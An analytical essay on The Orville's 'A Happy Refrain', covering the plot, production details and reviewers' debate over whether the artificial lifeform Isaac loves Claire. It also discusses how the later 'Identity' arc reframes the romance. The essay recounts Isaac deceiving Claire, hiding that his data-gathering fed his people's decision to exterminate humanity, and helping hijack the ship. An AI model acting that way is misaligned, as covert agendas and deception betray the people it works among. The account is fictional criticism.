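# The Orville episode "A Happy Refrain" and its romance between a human and an artificial lifeform

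## The episode and what happens in it

"A Happy Refrain" is the sixth episode of the second season of *The Orville*, an American science fiction comedy series. It first aired on Fox on January 31, 2019. The episode follows a romance between Claire Finn, the human doctor of a starship, and Isaac, the ship's science officer. Isaac is a machine who says he has no emotions, and he dates Claire to study human courtship. Seth MacFarlane, who created the series and plays the captain, wrote and directed the episode.

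*The Orville* is modelled on *Star Trek*, with some of the humour of *Family Guy*, the animated comedy for which MacFarlane is best known. According to Telltale TV's *The Orville*, Mark Jackson, the British stage actor who plays Isaac, told a convention audience that MacFarlane had offered to make a new *Star Trek* for CBS and made his own show when CBS said no. The series is set about 400 years from now aboard the USS Orville, an exploration ship of the Planetary Union, the alliance of species to which Earth belongs. MacFarlane plays the captain, Ed Mercer, whose ex-wife Kelly Grayson (Adrianne Palicki) is first officer. The ship has a simulator, which some reviewers call the holosuite, a room that creates solid, lifelike places and bodies. The crew use it for dinners, bowling and less respectable activities.

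Claire (Penny Johnson Jerald) is the chief medical officer and, by her own choice, the single mother of two boys, Marcus and Ty. Isaac is a Kaylon, an artificial lifeform from the planet Kaylon 1. He holds no Union commission. He represents his people on board, as Snowden explains in *'The Orville' Actor Mark Jackson Teases Season 2 Revelations About Isaac* (2019). His stated task is to gather data that will help the Kaylon decide whether to join the Union, though later episodes reveal another. The Kaylon have a low opinion of biological life. In the first episode of the series Mercer calls them "legendarily racist", and The Spool's *The Orville Recap* cites the line to show how odd a choice of partner Isaac is. Jackson told Carr in an interview about the part that the makers tend to avoid the word "robot" for Isaac, who would probably take offence.

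Isaac resembles Data, the android officer in *Star Trek: The Next Generation*, even in his line delivery, according to The A.V. Club's *Defying the Space Pope, Dr. Claire dates a robot on The Orville*. Unlike Isaac, though, Data wants to become more human and likes to please people.

### How Claire and Isaac came close

The attachment goes back to "Into the Fold", the eighth episode of the first season, which TV Fanatic's *Into the Fold* recounts scene by scene. Claire is taking her sons on holiday to a play planet. The usual pilot is busy, so Grayson sends Isaac to fly the shuttle, and Claire is not happy about it. Isaac watches the boys squabble and notes how she handles them. Then a jolt throws one of the boys' toys onto the navigation controls, and the shuttle falls through a fold in space that leaves it a thousand light years off course. It breaks in two as it lands on a moon, separating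 Claire from Isaac and the boys.

A local survivor locks Claire in a room high in a building, which leaves Isaac, who knows nothing about looking after children, in charge of her two frightened sons. He resets Marcus's dislocated knee with no bedside manner. He shoots an attacker who has seized Ty, and when a group of strangers demands that he hand the boys over, he stuns them all. At night, by the campsite, he tells the boys a story in their mother's voice. Ty catches the disease that has ravaged the moon. Claire escapes, kills her captor and reaches the shuttle to find that her son may die, and Isaac takes her hand, a gesture the boys have taught him. After the rescue, she goes to Engineering to thank him. She tells him that Ty misses him, and Isaac agrees to visit the boy in sickbay that evening.

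By the time of "A Happy Refrain", Isaac has been helping Claire's family for more than a year of the show's run. He gives Ty piano lessons and has advised Claire when Marcus got into trouble. SpoilerTV's *The Orville* (2019) professes no liking for romances and not much for either character, but still finds that this gradual build-up makes Claire's interest in Isaac believable.

### The plot

The episode takes place almost entirely on the ship. The crew's nominal mission is to observe a binary star, and *The Orville S2.6* (Musings of Middle-Aged Geek, 2019) rightly treats that mission as background.

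The episode opens in sickbay, where Claire wants Isaac's help with a medical paper. He brings her a banana, having noticed her "tendency to become cantankerous after 1600 hours", a line Snowden quotes in *Robot Isaac Takes Human Form For Romance On 'The Orville'* (2019). He also observes that she has changed her hair. An attentive suitor might do both things, but so might anyone who kept a log of her habits, as Isaac does. In the comic subplot, Bortus (Peter Macon), the ship's solemn alien second officer, has Claire grow him a moustache, which his husband hates.

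Ty then gives a piano recital for the crew, and Isaac congratulates Claire by saying, "There is a human phrase: you should be very proud of him." She confides in Grayson that she has feelings for Isaac and has probably had them since the shuttle crash, and Grayson encourages her to act on them. Claire nervously invites Isaac to a concert by the Union Symphony, which is touring the fleet. He accepts, replying, "Such an outing would yield substantial data regarding human behavioral patterns."

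Claire starts the romance. Bleeding Cool's *'The Orville'* (2019) and Sci-Fi Bulletin's *The Orville* agree with Snowden that she asks Isaac out, and the synopsis in SciFi Stream's *A Happy Refrain* has her "initiating a relationship that she knows he might not be capable of". The one scholarly review of the season, Brett's *The Orville, Season 2* (2021) in *SFRA Review*, correctly treats the relationship as part of Isaac's study of humans but wrongly says that he initiates it. This matters for how one judges Isaac, because he accepts a colleague's invitation and gives his reason on the spot, rather than seeking out a human to experiment on.

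Isaac consults John LaMarr (J. Lee), the chief engineer, and Gordon Malloy (Scott Grimes), the helmsman. They give him sensible advice, then sprint to the bridge to tell everybody. "A human and an artificial life-form are incompatible. It will not succeed," Bortus says in an exchange quoted on IMDb's *A Happy Refrain* page. Talla Keyali (Jessica Szohr), the new security chief, objects that they could just be two people in love. Captain Mercer starts to explain that Isaac has limitations, but Isaac walks in and Mercer has to pretend he was talking about his own father.

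On the evening of the date, Isaac comes to Claire's door with flowers, wearing a shirt and trousers over his metal body. They hear the orchestra in the shuttle bay, then go to the simulator for dinner in a recreation of her favourite restaurant on Earth. She tells him she misses the rain there. But Isaac has prepared for dinner by reading her personnel file, so he already knows everything she could tell him about herself, and they have little to talk about. He says he meant "to maximize efficiency so that our evening would conclude more promptly". She still kisses him good night.

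The next day the bridge crew want details. Keyali asks whether there were sparks. "Negative," says Isaac. "There was no equipment malfunction." He has concluded that he should be more spontaneous. When Mercer and Grayson reminisce about a cake Mercer once tried to bake for her, Isaac takes it as an instruction and brings a cake to Claire's quarters at three in the morning. She suggests they go back to how they were before.

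Isaac consults his friends again, this time at the simulator's bowling alley. (Snowden credits Malloy with the idea that follows; Musings of a Middle-Aged Geek credits LaMarr.) He asks Claire to meet him in the simulator, where she finds him waiting in the form of a young man, a simulated human body laid over his own. He has also deleted what he had learned about her, so that she can tell him herself. The deletion is the closest he comes to a sacrifice in the episode, since he came to gather information. It is also a technical fix for a problem she had described to him, and he carries it out as thoroughly as he had read the file. Without stopping to work out which it is, Claire changes the simulated restaurant into a copy of her own quarters, and they spend the night together.

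Claire, plainly in love, tells Grayson and Keyali about it afterwards and says Isaac anticipated her every need. Meanwhile, in Engineering, Isaac asks LaMarr how best to end the relationship, since he has all the data he needs and the study is complete. LaMarr advises him to behave so badly that Claire ends it herself, which should spare her some distress.

Claire comes home from her shift to find Isaac on her sofa with a beer, his feet up, in a stained undershirt and baggy underpants. "I am awaiting my dinner," he informs her. "This has caused me to become displeased." When she does not respond as planned, he tries a version of a boorish boyfriend's stock line, saying that since he is "incapable of stuttering", he can only presume that she heard him. She sees through the performance at once and gets the real reason out of him, which is worse. He says his research has finished, so they no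 longer need to be together, and she throws him out.

Bleeding Cool held that Isaac was never deceitful in his intentions. That is true of how he accepted Claire's invitation. He told her from the start what he wanted from it, which is part of why the break-up hurts. But the scene on the sofa is a deception, although a hopeless one, and it comes from a human friend's idea of kindness.

The crew take Claire's side and let Isaac know it. Claire drinks alone in the simulator, where Yaphit, a gelatinous engineer with a long-standing crush on her, appears as a man, as Isaac had done, but fails to win her over. Isaac learns that Ty has a new piano teacher. After he makes a calculation error, which is unheard of for a Kaylon, and talks it over with Mercer, he decides that he wants Claire back. He fakes a message calling her to the bridge. When she arrives, "Singin' in the Rain" plays, and Isaac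 overrides the environmental controls so that water pours from the ceiling onto everyone on the bridge. He apologises and asks to resume the relationship, and she accepts. This second start is arguably the only part of the romance that Isaac initiates. Malloy, soaked, says, "We are, without a doubt, the weirdest ship in the fleet." Claire and Isaac walk hand in hand into the simulator, and he takes his human form again as the door closes.

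### Making the episode

The concert scene showed a real orchestra of sixty on screen. Drew McManus (2019), in *Why The Classical Music Field Owes Seth MacFarlane, And Sci-Fi, Thanks*, explained why others in the orchestra business should notice. Science-fiction series had been spending more on live orchestras for their soundtracks, but producers rarely pay the far greater cost of showing working musicians on screen instead of actors holding instruments. McManus had once sat on a grants panel that backed a scheme to get opera into films and television by product placement, and he had never seen formal results from it. With this episode, a director was doing the same for the symphony orchestra on his own initiative. McManus puts the performance at 1 minute 11 seconds of screen time, while The Spool guessed three or four minutes. McManus also admired the nearly one minute of Chopin's E major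 étude from Opus 10 at Ty's recital, and as a former piano teacher he recognised Yaphit's whispered verdict to Claire: "I thought this was gonna suck but he's really good."

The conductor on screen is Mark Graham, who conducts film scores in Hollywood. In his few lines, he tells the audience what a pleasure it is to travel the galaxy every summer playing for the crews. McManus inferred from this that governments of the future pay for orchestras, under a system somewhere between the German state model and the music programmes of the American armed forces. McManus was also pleased to see a tuba, and noted that the players have digital music stands and still wear black.

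McManus called the concert integral to the plot, though he conceded that the conductor's speech is not. The music is integral because the orchestra plays "Singin' in the Rain", and Isaac later bases his apology on that tune and on Claire's remark at dinner about missing the rain. Bleeding Cool took the song as MacFarlane's tribute to his friend Debbie Reynolds, who starred in the 1952 film. A commenter at Musings of a Middle-Aged Geek wrote that the film's plot depends on revealing the unseen voice behind a performer, and that this episode does the same with two of its own cast.

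Norm Macdonald, the comedian who voices Yaphit, appears in person as the blob's human disguise. Jackson also shows his face, playing Isaac without the suit on the second date. The suit covers him completely, with no opening for the mouth, and he described the job to Pop Culturalist's *Exclusive Interview* as acting without a face. He said the theatre had prepared him well for this, since nobody beyond the twentieth row can see an actor's expression anyway. The original plan was to use his voice as recorded on set, but the sound had too much echo in the first episode, so the recording from his helmet microphone now serves only as a reference for the edit. He told the convention audience that it was unusual to play one character in two different ways, a little like being the Hulk, and that "A Happy Refrain" was more or less his favourite episode.

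He also told them that the crew shot the rain on another part of the stage because they needed more room than the usual set allowed. The cast stood on a giant green screen while the crew dumped a lot of water on them, and the actors went up one at a time to film their reactions. According to Telltale TV, Jackson said his own turn had to be short because the Isaac suit is full of wiring and was going to short-circuit.

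## Whether Isaac loves Claire

Readings of the romance depend on a mistake Isaac makes on the bridge some time after the break-up. He gets a calculation wrong and excuses himself to run a diagnostic on his own systems. According to TV Fanatic's summary, the diagnostic shows that Claire's presence had influenced his programming and that her absence is causing problems. He then talks to Captain Mercer, who knows about heartbreak from his own marriage. In Musings of a Middle-Aged Geek's account, Mercer mostly spells out what Isaac has already guessed, that he misses Claire and wants her back. Isaac then apologizes to Claire and, as paraphrased in The Orville Wiki's *Isaac*, tells her that he is better with her than without her.

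Viewers have interpreted Isaac's relationship with Claire in three ways. Isaac may feel nothing, in which case Claire, the crew and the audience supply the feeling. He may have an attachment that shows in how his mind works, which would be love in the form open to a machine. Or he may stand for an emotionally distant man, which would make the episode about human dating. The Spool wrote that MacFarlane consistently keeps viewers at a distance from Isaac's motives, and the disagreement among viewers supports this view.

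### The two deletions

Isaac removes Claire from his mind twice, and most recaps mention only one of the two occasions, so it is easy to confuse them.

Snowden, The Orville Wiki and Sci-Fi Bulletin all describe Isaac erasing the file before the second date. The evidence that he tries to remove her again after the break-up is thinner. Nick Wanserski, reviewing the episode for The A.V. Club, wrote that the diagnostic traces the botched analysis to Isaac's attempts to "minimize the presence of Claire" in his brain. That may mean something less than deleting her, and TV Fanatic's summary attributes the fault to her absence without mentioning a removal. But both accounts place the cause after the break-up, and neither connects the fault with the erased file.

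The order of events counts against the idea that Isaac only wants more data. He deletes a good deal of data about Claire before the second date, and his work doesn't suffer for it in any of these recaps. The error comes after he has completed his study, when only Claire is missing.

The episode doesn't explain how Isaac knows at the end that Claire misses the rain, which she mentions at the first dinner, before he has erased anything. Perhaps he deleted only the file and kept what she had told him in person, although Snowden says he erased everything. Perhaps she told him again over the second dinner. Either way, he still knew about the rain after trying to minimize her, so that attempt cannot have been very thorough.

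### Isaac as a machine that feels nothing

Isaac says that he feels nothing, which is the obvious reason to think so. Grayson believes him, and even as she encourages Claire to trust herself, she reminds her that Isaac is incapable of emotion. Mark Jackson took the same view in interviews in 2022, after playing Isaac for three seasons. "He only does anything because it makes sense to him," Jackson says in Looper's *How Mark Jackson Evokes Emotion As A Robot In The Orville*. The one exception is a short period in the third season when an implant gives Isaac emotions.

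Jackson also had an explanation for viewers who see more than that. When they think Isaac looks sad or contemplative, he told TV Fanatic, "it's our projecting onto him," meaning that we read feelings into a being that may have none. Jackson had struggled to act inside the suit until he realised, during the second season, that he was a puppeteer. Playing Isaac in human form posed the opposite problem, because his face was visible and he had to control it. He told Looper that it is hard to take the emotion out of a performance because actors are human and want to communicate. When he drifted into emoting, MacFarlane would bring him back.

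Some viewers do what Jackson describes, and so does Claire. Snowden, watching the crew snub Isaac after the break-up, saw no sign that he was upset but thought his body language showed that he was taking in their remarks. Set the Tape's reviewer noted in *The Orville 2×06* that Jackson's human face is as blank as the mask, but welled up at the date anyway. The wiki quotes Claire saying of the second date, "He figured out a way to say, 'I'm trying. Let me try,'" although Isaac had actually followed a friend's suggestion. Carr (2019), in *The Orville Season 2 Episode 6 Review*, observed that all the talk about the romance humanises Isaac, however detached he remains.

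A viewer in MetaFilter's discussion *The Orville: A Happy Refrain* (2019) made the strongest case that Isaac doesn't love Claire. To this viewer, Isaac's account of missing her sounded like inconvenience at how his life had changed. He missed her "like a computer 'misses' a deleted subroutine". The viewer therefore thought Mercer's advice to win her back was terrible. In the viewer's opinion, Isaac should have told her honestly that he had no business in a romance and would like things to go back to how they were, which was probably all he wanted.

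The error is consistent with this view. A ship's computer that has come to rely on a beacon will make mistakes when the beacon goes dark, and people don't take those mistakes as evidence of loneliness.

Jackson's warning about projection has a limit, though, because a blank mask is no better evidence that Isaac isn't sad than that he is. Another viewer on MetaFilter found the episode uncomfortable because Isaac's literal-minded reactions were close to their own in similar situations. People who react this way have feelings that others miss. Jackson doesn't quite keep to his own rule either. Isaac later promises to look after Claire's descendants and explains that it will be fascinating to observe them. Jackson laughed at this and said Isaac was probably "putting on a bit of a face", which only makes sense if Isaac has feelings he isn't showing.

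### Attachment without feeling

Several reviewers thought the relationship had affected Isaac but hedged about how. Set the Tape wrote that he develops an attachment "in his own distinct way", despite being only a machine. Musings of a Middle-Aged Geek held that Claire makes some kind of impression on him, even if it is not love in the conventional sense. Bleeding Cool wrote that his programming came to care for her, putting "programming" in quotation marks.

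All of them describe a functional attachment, meaning a dependence on someone that shows in how a mind works and what it does, whether or not that mind feels anything. Isaac says he lacks felt emotion, which is emotion experienced from the inside. Brett made the stronger claim in the *SFRA Review* that Isaac develops "a true emotional bond" with Claire.

The diagnostic is very strong evidence of functional attachment, since Isaac's mind had changed to accommodate Claire and works worse without her. But it does not show that he feels emotion. An observation favours one explanation over another only if it is more likely under the first, and Isaac's calculation error could be expected from either a heartbroken officer or an unfeeling machine that had built Claire into its routines and then lost her. We would readily infer heartache from the same mistake by a human colleague because we already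 know that humans can feel it, but whether Isaac can is the point in dispute.

The diagnostic does weaken one argument against Isaac loving Claire, his own statement that he has no emotions. He apparently did not know how far she had altered his programming until he looked, so his knowledge of his own mind is incomplete. His statement still carries some weight, because nothing in the recaps suggests that he found an emotion along with the fault he was looking for.

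Isaac's wish to resume the romance is harder to explain away than the error. If he only wanted to fix a fault, he had simpler options. He could have stopped trying to minimize Claire, or waited for his processes to settle. He could have asked to resume the piano lessons and the joint papers, which is roughly what the MetaFilter viewer thought he wanted. Instead he asked to resume the romance, which he had already studied to his satisfaction. A skeptic could still answer that Mercer had talked to him about winning her back, and that Isaac takes human advice very literally, as the cake at three in the morning showed.

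A scene in the third season, after the couple have separated again, makes that answer less convincing. An admiral who was once briefly married to Claire remarks that Isaac also seems to find her daily absence hard to process, and Isaac agrees that they have this in common. By the wiki's dates, about a year has passed. If Isaac were only missing a routine, a mind as fast as his would probably have adjusted by then.

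Isaac may also have caused some of the change himself. Jackson told Winter Is Coming that the character's whole journey is an attempt to reprogram himself to work better with humans, "particularly Claire obviously". If so, his attachment is partly the result of deliberate effort. That would make it closer to what people ordinarily mean by love than the beacon comparison allows, since a computer does not try to change itself to suit a beacon.

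Bleeding Cool's reviewer had a different complaint, that Isaac saw nothing wrong in what he did and then suddenly acquired doubt, compassion and insecurity, none of which he had shown before. The reviewer argued that MacFarlane had left himself no other way to reunite the couple, as a romantic comedy requires, so he changed the character. This is partly fair, since Isaac's compassion does appear just when the plot needs it. His dependence is better prepared, because the writers had spent a good part of two seasons making him part of Claire's family, and it would be odder if a machine built to learn from people had not changed as a result.

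### The robot as a distant man

Ryan Britt dismissed all this in Den of Geek's *The Orville Season 2 Episode 6 Review*, writing that Isaac's being a robot is "simply a stand-in for him being an emotionless asshole", as in any television episode where mismatched characters date. Wanserski saw the same thing in the break-up. He found it cute that Isaac notices Claire's hair and her hunger, but he was less fond of the completed study, which he read as a version of the old joke about the man who tires of a woman once he has slept with her.

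MacFarlane's own description of the series supports them. In *Seth MacFarlane on Using Science Fiction to Explore Humanity*, he told the physicist and podcaster Sean Carroll that the show takes elements of our society and tells stories about them "in an allegorical fashion". Earlier in the same season, Bortus becomes addicted to simulated pornography. Carroll remarked that this was a very human worry, and MacFarlane related it to phones and their effect on relationships. If Bortus can stand for a husband with a phone, it is also reasonable to read Isaac as a bad boyfriend.

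The plot makes sense if Isaac is read as a human man. He makes an error at work because he is distracted by a break-up he thought he wanted. He then has second thoughts and wants to resume the relationship, and the story ends in the rain, as romances often do. One might object that this man would be more awkward than callous. The episode reminded a MetaFilter viewer of asking around for dating advice in the first year of college, much of which turned out to be harmful.

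Some of the story has no good human counterpart, however. A man cannot delete what he knows about a woman so that she can have the pleasure of telling him. And the man in the old joke makes excuses, whereas Isaac, once his performance on the sofa has failed, gives Claire the real reason. Britt himself traced the couple's biggest problem to the fact that Isaac is a robot with an enormous database. (Anyone who has looked up a date online has done the same thing on a small scale, so this is not fatal to him.)

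More seriously, the allegory does not settle whether Isaac loves Claire. Distant men in romantic comedies have feelings they cannot express, and the plot is there to bring those feelings out. A viewer who sees Isaac as such a man has therefore already assumed that he has an inner life. Britt and Wanserski could be right about all the jokes, and it would still be unclear whether Isaac, as a machine, has feelings.

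### Devotion or research

The rain on the bridge is poor evidence that Isaac loves Claire, although it looks like the most romantic thing he does. In the DVD Talk thread that DJariya (2019) opened as *The Orville (S2E06)*, a viewer called dhmac at first thought the gesture out of character. dhmac then reasoned that Isaac's research on romance had probably taught him that people like surprise presents, so he decided he should surprise her. Musings of a Middle-Aged Geek pointed out that every third romantic film has a scene like this one, so Isaac could easily have found the idea in his research.

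Isaac could research romance and still be devoted to Claire, just as human suitors can copy films and mean it. The question is whether anything in his gesture goes beyond what research would produce. The cake had nothing to do with Claire, but the rain and the tune both came from their first date, so he had become better at paying attention to her in particular. But he had been paying close attention to her since the banana, when he was collecting data.

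Wanserski called the scene the most human decision of all, a grand public gesture that is awkward and inconvenient for everyone watching. But such a gesture is persuasive from a human partly because he risks humiliation in front of his colleagues. If Isaac cannot feel embarrassment, he takes no such risk. Wanserski's last description of the couple has Claire ecstatic and Isaac looking like a robot, "possibly a robot in love," which is about as much as the evidence supports.

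### Whether love needs feeling on both sides

If Isaac is attached to Claire but feels nothing, whether he loves her depends on whether love is essentially a feeling. If it is, he does not love her, and her love is unrequited however well he behaves. One MetaFilter viewer took this view, writing that a machine cannot return her feelings, and found it sad that Claire was lonely enough to put up with being his experiment.

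But love may instead be a way of valuing someone: caring how her life goes for her own sake, treating her as irreplaceable, and staying with her. A being without felt emotion could in principle do all of that. Someone who thinks love requires feeling will say that this kind of valuing is hollow unless it feels like something to the one who does it. Someone who thinks love is a way of valuing can reply that feelings come and go in any long marriage, and we don't say the love stops each time they go. That reply is good but incomplete, because the spouses in that marriage have felt something at some point, and Isaac, at the time of this episode, has not.

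Even on the more generous standard, dependence is not enough for love, since people also do better with coffee than without it. In the wiki's paraphrase, Isaac's apology is about how he does with Claire, with little about how she does with him. There are some signs that he takes her wellbeing into account. He gave up his data so that she could enjoy the second date, and he apologised for how he had treated her. But he ended the romance as soon as he had nothing more to learn from it. He never looks for a substitute for Claire, but the story doesn't show whether someone similar would have cleared the fault just as well.

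Musings of a Middle-Aged Geek asked whether any of this matters if Claire is satisfied. It matters to whether Isaac loves her, but whether the relationship is good for her is a separate question. When TV Fanatic asked Penny Johnson Jerald what Claire gains from a partner who cannot return her emotion, she said, "An awful lot." She pointed to a single dance in the third season, while the implant is working, which Claire will always remember. She added that Claire fell in love with someone who always tells the truth and is "not able to lie", not with someone who returned her feelings.

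Isaac does deceive Claire, both with the act with the beer and with the fake message that brings her to the bridge. But he does not fake a feeling to get her back. In Snowden's account and the wiki's, he apologises, says that he is better with her and asks to continue the relationship, but he does not say that he loves her in either account.

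## How the Kaylon story changes the romance

Isaac helps his people hijack the ship in "Identity", which began airing three weeks after he and Claire got back together in "A Happy Refrain". "A Happy Refrain" aired on January 31, 2019, and the two parts of "Identity" aired on February 21 and 28. The only episode between them was "Deflectors", a murder mystery about Bortus's former boyfriend, which aired on February 14.

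"Identity" begins by continuing the romance, which Space.com's *'The Orville' Gives Us a Thrilling Ride in 'Identity — Part I'* describes as blossoming. TV Fanatic's *Identity, Pt.1* recounts that Isaac is beating Marcus and Ty at a game, as usual, when Claire comes home and she and Isaac tell the boys that they are dating. The boys are pleased. Isaac then falls to the floor, inert. Nobody on board knows how to repair him, so Mercer gets permission to take him to Kaylon 1, where no Union ship has landed before.

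The Kaylon explain that they switched Isaac off because he had gathered the data his mission required and had no further purpose. Mercer persuades them to revive him, but Isaac chooses to stay on Kaylon 1, and Claire cannot talk him out of it. At his farewell party he tells the boys he has no doubt they will grow into "competent and productive adults". Ty gives him a drawing of the four of them, and Isaac drops it in a corridor.

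Ty goes after Isaac to return the drawing and finds a cavern full of bones under the city. They belong to the Builders, the biological species that made the Kaylon as servants and kept them enslaved after they became sentient. The Kaylon killed them all. Isaac's real assignment aboard the Orville was to judge whether the species of the Union were worth preserving, and after reviewing his data, the Kaylon decide that they are not. They seize the ship, which Isaac helps them fly, and set course for Earth with a fleet. Claire demands to know what he thinks of this and calls him a son of a bitch when he won't answer. The Spool praised the outburst because Claire had spent weeks excusing his behaviour on the grounds that his mind works differently.

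### What the data was for

When Isaac accepted Claire's invitation to the concert, he truthfully told her that the evening would yield data about human behaviour. He didn't tell her that the data would be used in deciding whether her species should live. Claire thought she was going out with a curious colleague, so she couldn't have consented to being evidence in that decision. Bleeding Cool's defence of Isaac, that he was never deceitful in his intentions, is much harder to accept after "Identity".

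It is less clear how much the romance contributed to the verdict. According to Persons (2022), in *The Orville's "From Unknown Graves" Asks Us to Consider the Flawed Logic of Prejudice*, the Kaylon first attributed their makers' cruelty to all organic intelligence, then downloaded Isaac's experiences and concluded that extermination was the only solution. Those experiences presumably included Claire, who had taken him into her family, but if they contained anything in her favour, it did not change the verdict. The Kaylon leader, Primary (called Kaylon Prime in some reviews), argues mainly from the human record of violence, calling humans "destructive creatures" and saying it would be foolish to form an alliance with them.

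A skeptic could also use Isaac's mission to explain why he went back to Claire. The crew were snubbing him after the break-up, and he needed their cooperation to observe them, so making peace with the ship's doctor would have helped. I doubt that this explains enough, even for an agent as literal as Isaac, because an apology would have repaired his standing without a romance, and by his own account he already had all the data on courtship he needed. The Kaylon also recalled him soon afterwards. "Identity" makes his original decision to date Claire look much worse, but his return to her remains almost as puzzling as before.

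Isaac's departure for Kaylon 1 repeats the break-up on a larger scale. He left Claire when he finished studying courtship, and he leaves the ship when he finishes studying its crew. Viewers also disagreed about whether dropping the drawing was as heartless as it looks. One commenter on The A.V. Club's *The Orville takes Isaac home in a fantastic episode* suspected that Isaac had dropped it to lure Ty, and the adults looking for him, to the bones. Another pointed out that such an intelligent being could have found a wastepaper bin. The review itself warned that people project humanity onto everything they own, and that Isaac makes this easy because he is shaped like a person and speaks good English.

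### What changed Isaac's mind

In the second part, the Kaylon hold the crew in the shuttle bay. Musings of Middle-Aged Geek's *The Orville, S2.9* (2019) describes Claire and both boys listening there as Mercer and Grayson try to work out a plan. Claire tells her sons that Isaac is gone and will not help them, but Ty insists that Isaac will save them, according to Den of Geek's *The Orville Season 2 Episode 9 Review*.

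For a long time Ty seems to be wrong about Isaac, who gives curt, evasive answers when the crew appeal to him. Isaac first shows doubt after Mercer tries to secretly warn another Union ship. The Kaylon destroy that ship and choose an ensign from the Orville to die as punishment. According to The A.V. Club's *The Orville goes big and goes home*, Isaac tries to convince the other Kaylon that keeping the ensign alive is logical. He fails, and they put the ensign out of an airlock.

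Ty and Yaphit then crawl through the vents and send a warning to Earth. The Kaylon catch Ty, and Primary orders Isaac, whose loyalty he already doubts, to kill the boy. Isaac tears off Primary's head instead. He then sets off an electromagnetic pulse that shuts down every Kaylon on board, himself included, and the crew retake the ship. Grayson and Malloy have persuaded the Krill, old enemies of the Union, to help, and the Krill arrive in time to save Earth.

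The sequence of events suggests that the children mattered more to Isaac than the romance. Claire was a prisoner, and he was helping to fly a fleet that meant to exterminate her species, so he had reason to act much earlier if his attachment to her had been enough. He offered an argument on the ensign's behalf, but he killed his own leader for Ty. His connection to Ty was also older than the romance, going back to the night on the moon when he told the boys a story in their mother's voice.

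A commenter at The A.V. Club complained that a traitor who turns back only when told to kill someone he knows is a very worn device, and that *Star Trek* had used it several times. That is fair, but the device is useful here because it comes so soon after the ensign's death that it invites a comparison. The comparison is imperfect because Primary ordered Isaac to kill Ty himself, whereas other Kaylon killed the ensign. Isaac may have balked at doing the killing rather than at losing this particular boy.

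Isaac's bond with the boys is also hard to separate from his relationship with Claire. She first had feelings for him because of how he had looked after her sons, and killing one of them would have destroyed whatever he had with her. The Spool credited his change of sides to his love for all three, which it now considered legitimate, and added that the Kaylon built Isaac after the uprising, so he had never been a slave. Primary tries to make up for this by having him read *Roots*, Alex Haley's novel about American slavery, a choice the reviewer found tone-deaf. Isaac's lack of a grudge helps explain how he could change sides, but the rest of the explanation has to come from the people he had lived with.

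Isaac never gives his own reason. The A.V. Club liked this and expected his first venture into ethics to be a continuing conversation. The Spool thought the redemption clumsy because the battles left so little time for it. Afterwards, the Union considers deactivating Isaac permanently. When an admiral proposes a kill switch, Mercer answers that such thinking led the Kaylon to murder their makers. Isaac stays, telling Claire, "I have no home." She has begun to forgive him but warns him that it will take time.

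The season finale, "The Road Not Taken", which aired on April 25, shows what would have happened without Claire. A failed memory wipe has changed the past. Grayson turned Mercer down after their first date, neither of them served on the Orville, and Claire never joined the crew. She and Isaac therefore never became a couple, Isaac never changed sides, and the Kaylon destroyed life on Earth and then conquered half the known galaxy. The surviving officers raise the wreck of the Orville from the Pacific and use Isaac's research to send Claire back in time. She completes the memory wipe and vanishes, apparently restoring the history in which she meets Isaac.

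This explanation names the romance and is the series' most direct statement of how much the relationship mattered. However, it can't separate the effect of the romance from that of the children, because if Claire never came aboard, neither did Marcus and Ty. Isaac therefore lost his piano pupil as well as his girlfriend. He also lost Mercer and Grayson, who had treated him as a colleague. The finale does show that Isaac would not have turned against the Kaylon through his own reasoning alone. Living with particular people changed what he did, and this decided Earth's fate, but the finale doesn't show whether he felt anything for them.

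### Whether the romance prepared the betrayal

Reviewers of "Identity" disagreed about whether they should have seen the twist coming. SpoilerTV wrote that the series had blindsided its audience only two episodes after establishing the relationship, exposing a dark side in Isaac that "no one saw coming". Set the Tape (2019) was just as surprised, and thought the twist was shocking because Isaac had become the mother's partner and a father figure to her boys. It compared the twist to learning that Spock had been a sleeper agent for the Vulcans all through the original *Star Trek*. Sci-Fi Bulletin described the first part as a neat continuation of the romance that hid a big knife behind its back.

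At least one viewer, the blogger bobcanada92 (2019), had anticipated this, writing earlier of an uneasy feeling that the Kaylon leader would decide to eradicate the Union once Isaac turned in his report. The blogger had expected this to happen in the season finale or the third season, and now declared the romance finished. That prediction was less accurate.

The Spool made the best case that the writers had prepared for the betrayal. Its reviewer found the turn organic, even after so much affection, because "Identity" returned to a question from "A Happy Refrain", whether Isaac cared for Claire and her sons or was only observing them for his isolated home world. I think this is right, and viewers could still be surprised because they had taken it as a joke about a bad boyfriend when Isaac said, in almost every scene of the courtship, that he was collecting data. The A.V. Club's reviewer admitted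 to always taking his vague diplomatic mission at face value.

Musings of Middle-Aged Geek's *The Orville S2.8* (2019) read the title as also referring to the identity of the series, which the episode might have altered for good. Brett compared the revelation about the Builders to *Battlestar Galactica*, where machines also turn on the people who made them. Under either reading, the romance is more than a decoy, because without it Isaac's betrayal would have been a plot about an untrustworthy ambassador, and his return would have needed another cause.

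Most of what is known about the planning comes from Mark Jackson, who told TV Fanatic in 2022 that MacFarlane had described Isaac's arc to him "before we started filming" and that much of it concerned Claire. Jackson did not make clear which season he meant. He then said he was delighted that the third season resumed the romance, which suggests he meant that season, but the interviewer had been asking about the relationship from its beginning.

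Some of it was certainly improvised. In Looper's *The Orville's Mark Jackson Discusses Acting Like A Robot*, Jackson said that nobody expected Isaac to appear as a human when Jackson was cast, and he did not think MacFarlane did either. Jackson rehearsed without the suit while acting as if he had it on, and he believes MacFarlane saw this and decided to use it. The simulated body in which Isaac wins Claire over on their second date probably came from MacFarlane watching Jackson rehearse.

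There is better evidence of a plan within the second season. Just after "A Happy Refrain" aired, Jackson promised Snowden Isaac's backstory, epic two-part episodes and huge space battles. MacFarlane wrote both "A Happy Refrain" and the second part of "Identity", which was produced and aired three episodes later. He probably knew where the data was going when he wrote Isaac's line about "substantial data".

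### Isaac's crisis in the third season

The third season moved to Hulu and opened on June 2, 2022 with "Electric Sheep". The crew have not forgiven Isaac. Charly Burke (Anne Winters), a new navigator, blames him because the woman she loved died in the Kaylon attack. Marcus tells Isaac that he wishes he were dead, and Isaac ends his own life. Claire and Ty are devastated, and Marcus regrets what he said. LaMarr finds a way to restore Isaac, but only Burke has the skill to do it. She refuses at first, then restores him.

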